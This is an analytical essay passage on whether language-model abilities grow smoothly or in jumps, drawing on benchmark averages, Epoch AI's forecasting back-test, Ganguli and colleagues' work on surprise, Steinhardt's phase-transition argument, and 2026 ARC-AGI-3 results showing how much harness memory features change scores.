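The average was again on trend. None of the four tasks is plain arithmetic or word unscrambling, so GPT-4's results on them can't have tested forecasts about those skills.

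Training compute rose roughly 65-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, by the estimate Finnveden used. The three averages stayed on trend over that range, which is decent evidence that nothing dramatic happened to broad language ability. They are weaker evidence for the exact shape of the curve, because several of the benchmarks were nearly solved by then, and a score near the ceiling can't be far from any sensible forecast.

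### A hundred tasks with a hundred thresholds

Averages can stay smooth even if every single task jumps. Suppose a test suite has 100 tasks, and each goes straight from 0 to 100% when training compute passes that task's threshold. If the thresholds are spread evenly over five tenfold increases in compute, 20 tasks jump during each one. Each jump adds one point to the mean, which therefore rises by a steady 20 points per tenfold increase. (Michaud and colleagues explain the smooth fall of loss in the same way, with skills in place of tasks.)

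Real thresholds won't be so tidy. If each task independently has a probability p of jumping during the next tenfold increase, the gain in the mean varies around p with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of tasks. With p at 0.2 and 100 tasks, that is 4 points, so the mean will usually gain between 12 and 28. With ten tasks it is 13 points, and the average can look quite jumpy.

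All of this depends on independence. If any two tasks' jumps have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation becomes

√(p(1 − p) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n))

With ρ at 0.3, it is 22 points for both 100 and 10,000 tasks, because adding tasks averages out the chance variation in each one but not the effect of a shared cause.

One such cause is a skill that many tasks need and no model has yet. Suppose the 100 tasks have scattered thresholds as before, but 40 of them also require one shared skill. Until a model has that skill, it fails all 40, however good it is at everything else they involve.

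| Training compute (smallest model = 1) | Mean score, no shared skill needed | Shared skill arrives just before 1,000 | Shared skill arrives just before 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| 100 | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 80% | 48% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the middle case, the mean gains 36 points in one step because 24 tasks lacked only the shared skill. In the last case, the mean gains 52 points because 40 tasks lacked only that skill, or would have lacked only that skill by the end of the step. So the size of the jump depends on how late the model learns the shared skill relative to the others.

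Some skills may help with many tasks at once. Writing out intermediate steps raises scores on many kinds of reasoning problem, and in an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, knowing the test format raised scores across MMLU's subjects. The narrow-task argument is about addition, whose procedure few other tasks need, so it gives no reason to expect that the next thing a model learns will be equally isolated.

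Emberson and Edelman reported in January 2026, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, that benchmark scores are well correlated even across domains. This is weaker evidence against the independence assumption than it seems. In the first column of the table, the average of any 50 tasks correlates almost perfectly with the average of the other 50 simply because both rise with compute. A forecaster needs to know whether tasks jump in the same step after the general trend is removed, which is harder to measure.

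### Epoch's back-test

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares forecasts of average performance across tasks with forecasts of single tasks. Owen's logistic fits to BIG-Bench and MMLU come from this paper, which covers 36 model sizes from 11 families, over five orders of magnitude of compute.

Owen used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its parameter count and amount of training data, then converted that loss into the compute an efficiently trained model would need to reach it. This puts models trained in very different ways on one scale. He then held out the results of the stronger models, fitted a sigmoid to the rest and measured how far its forecasts were from the held-out results.

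Forecasts of average scores across whole benchmarks missed by 6 percentage points on average when they looked up to one order of magnitude ahead, and the errors grew beyond that. More than half of the single tasks had a forecast error below 10%, but some, particularly multiple-choice tasks, had much larger errors. The single-task forecasts still clearly beat guessing, and they also beat a simple baseline that used each task's average.

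This is roughly what scattered thresholds would produce. It isn't a strong test of the shared-skill case, because a back-test covers only the surprises that fell within its data. Epoch AI also warns that the method needs some progress to extrapolate from, and that steep rises are hard to foresee from weak models alone. So the averages were predictable partly because they had already begun to rise.

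The back-test produced one numerical forecast: if trends held, the average on BIG-Bench would pass the human level of 80% at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a roughly 90% chance of doing so by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The cautious estimate is about eight times the central one, even for a broad average with plenty of data.

### The one ability that matters

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, accept that averages are smooth but draw nearly the opposite lesson. They compare a specific task, which is a tiny part of what a model might write, to a single day's weather, which is harder to predict than a season's average.

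The weather comparison explains why both kinds of forecast can be right, and why the smooth one may still not be reassuring. Someone deciding whether to sail needs to know if a storm is coming, and the seasonal average is little help with that. Ganguli and colleagues chose harmless examples, but they argue that harmful abilities could appear the same way, absent in small models and hard to anticipate in large ones.

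The first of the three cases is GPT-3's three-digit addition. The second is MMLU, on which Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, little better than guessing, while the 280-billion-parameter version reached 60%. The third is a family of Google models that write short programs. Their success rate rose from 6% to 13% as size roughly doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after improving very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

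MMLU is the most interesting of the three examples because it is too broad for a jump to be dismissed as one narrow trick. But the Gopher figures compare models that differ nearly fifty-fold in size, and when Epoch plotted many more models, MMLU scores followed a fairly predictable S-curve. The programming example is hardly dramatic either, since 13% is still a low score. Addition, the narrowest of the three tasks, remains the best example.

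Their argument about harm holds without those examples, though, because it requires only scattered thresholds, the same assumption that explains the smooth average. Suppose 5 of the 100 hypothetical tasks are dangerous, and 20 of the 100 will jump during the next tenfold increase in compute. If nobody knows which 20, the chance that they include at least one dangerous task is about 68%. The mean still rises by exactly the predicted 20 points. Since a single task moves the mean by only one point, a dangerous jump would be too small to distinguish from Epoch's typical error of 6 points.

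Ganguli and colleagues add that an average includes only the abilities someone thought to test. They give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. An ability nobody has tried to elicit has no curve, jumpy or smooth. They also think predictable averages make this problem worse, because predictability lowers the risk of investing in larger models and so speeds up their deployment.

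In a broader argument the same year, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt said he expected quantitative growth to keep producing qualitatively new behaviour, as it does in other fields. Uranium, for example, does nothing special in small amounts but sets off a nuclear reaction when enough of it is packed densely. He uses "phase transition" only for sharp changes like this one and acknowledges that other qualitative changes are gradual.

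He lists four developments from the history of AI: cheap storage, which made learning from data practical in the 1990s; the compute that made deep networks work around 2015; few-shot prompting in 2020; and grokking in 2021. The gaps between them are getting shorter, so he reasons that extrapolating from past trends means expecting trends to break more often, which makes extrapolation itself less reliable.

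The argument is clever, but it rests on only four cases. Steinhardt admits that such a small sample invites selection and recency bias, though he offered to bet that more cases would follow. The cases also differ in kind. The first two are changes in what researchers could do, spread over many years, while grokking occurs in small networks trained on artificial problems. His evidence for few-shot prompting includes a steep rise in GPT-3's translation scores between 100 and 400 million parameters, but these are BLEU scores, which can exaggerate a jump.

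Steinhardt thinks extrapolation has some use, and notes that empirical findings often hold surprisingly far beyond where people found them. His disagreement with Finnveden is smaller than it first appears. Finnveden forecasts average performance over known tasks and says that new methods could upset the forecast, while Steinhardt expects the new behaviours to come from outside those tasks.

### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

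Recent results let us compare one test with a broad index over the same months. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation introduced *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. Language and outside knowledge don't help. People can solve every game, but The Decoder reported at the time that every leading AI model scored below 1%.

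By early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score on the foundation's own test set-up, at 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports two scores from the months in between.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Odds | Improvement in odds over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in spring | 0.5% | 1 to 199 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 1 to 12 | 17-fold |
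| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 1 to 2.3 | 5-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 to 1 | 4-fold |

As with GPT-3's three-digit addition, the largest improvement in odds came while the score was still under 10%, and the largest gain in points came afterwards. A forecaster watching only in spring would have had almost nothing to go on. One who had seen Sol and Opus 5 should have expected a large rise. (The odds are a loose device here, since the score also depends on how few moves a player needs, and the models come from two companies.)

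Epoch AI also publishes the Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Globaia explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that rate, it would rise by about 6 points over the five months in which the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 62 percentage points.

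The two trends are compatible. If a test's score is a logistic function of general ability, steady growth in ability raises the score from near its minimum to near its maximum in a limited time. To match the ARC-AGI-3 scores, the curve would have to rise from 10% to 90% in about four months of ordinary progress. That is steep, but the games all make the same demands, and a test made up of similar items should have a steep curve.

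A second broad measure, the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, did not change when Astra came out. Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced, according to TNW. It made far fewer false claims on a test of knowledge (51% against 92%), but did worse on economically weighted tasks, on customer support for banks and on long documents, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. A flat average can therefore hide a jump on one task, much as Ganguli and colleagues warned, and also declines on others.

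Straight lines on an index also deserve some suspicion, because a brief surge of two or three points would be hard to tell from noise. Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, so old scores can shift by a few points. The uncertainty on a single model's score is often just as large. For example, the 90% range for OpenAI's o1-mini runs from 133 to 138, or about four months of progress.

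The slope has changed at least once. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though the early data are very uncertain. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that produces them. Models without reasoning have advanced by only 6 points a year since September 2024. So a new way of training nearly doubled the rate of progress on a broad average, which is a surprise for a trend forecaster, though the change took place gradually over months.

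### Scale, methods and the harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a poor test of Finnveden's conclusion, which concerned scaling alone. The scores are compared over calendar time, during which much besides scale changed. OpenAI credits Astra to years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. We can't tell from the scores how much of the rise would have happened if OpenAI had only made its previous model larger.

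The harness, the software that controls what a model retains from one move to the next, also mattered a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model with two harnesses. With the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

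| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At low effort, better memory adds 80 points without changing the model's parameters. The same two features had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia.

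This looks very much like the shared missing skill in the hypothetical suite. The games have different rules, but all of them require a player to remember what it has already worked out. Once models have that memory, many games become solvable together. ARC Prize also describes a pattern within each game that is close to Finnveden's trick. Once a leading model has understood the rules, it generally needs about as few moves as a person does. The foundation had expected models to keep wasting moves even in games they could finish.

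ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" but declines to call it AGI (artificial general intelligence), which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. "Step-function change" is a fair description of Astra's progress in learning unfamiliar games, but it claims more about general capabilities than the broad measures support. The foundation itself says that its games, unlike the real world, are closed and deterministic.

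For dangerous abilities, the harness results matter more than the smooth index. A developer who tests a model with a minimal harness and finds a score of 17% might conclude that the ability is years away, when a change of settings could raise the score to 98% the same day. Testing the model with the best tools and memory a user could give it would reveal this, but extrapolating from smaller models or averaging over a hundred other tasks would not.
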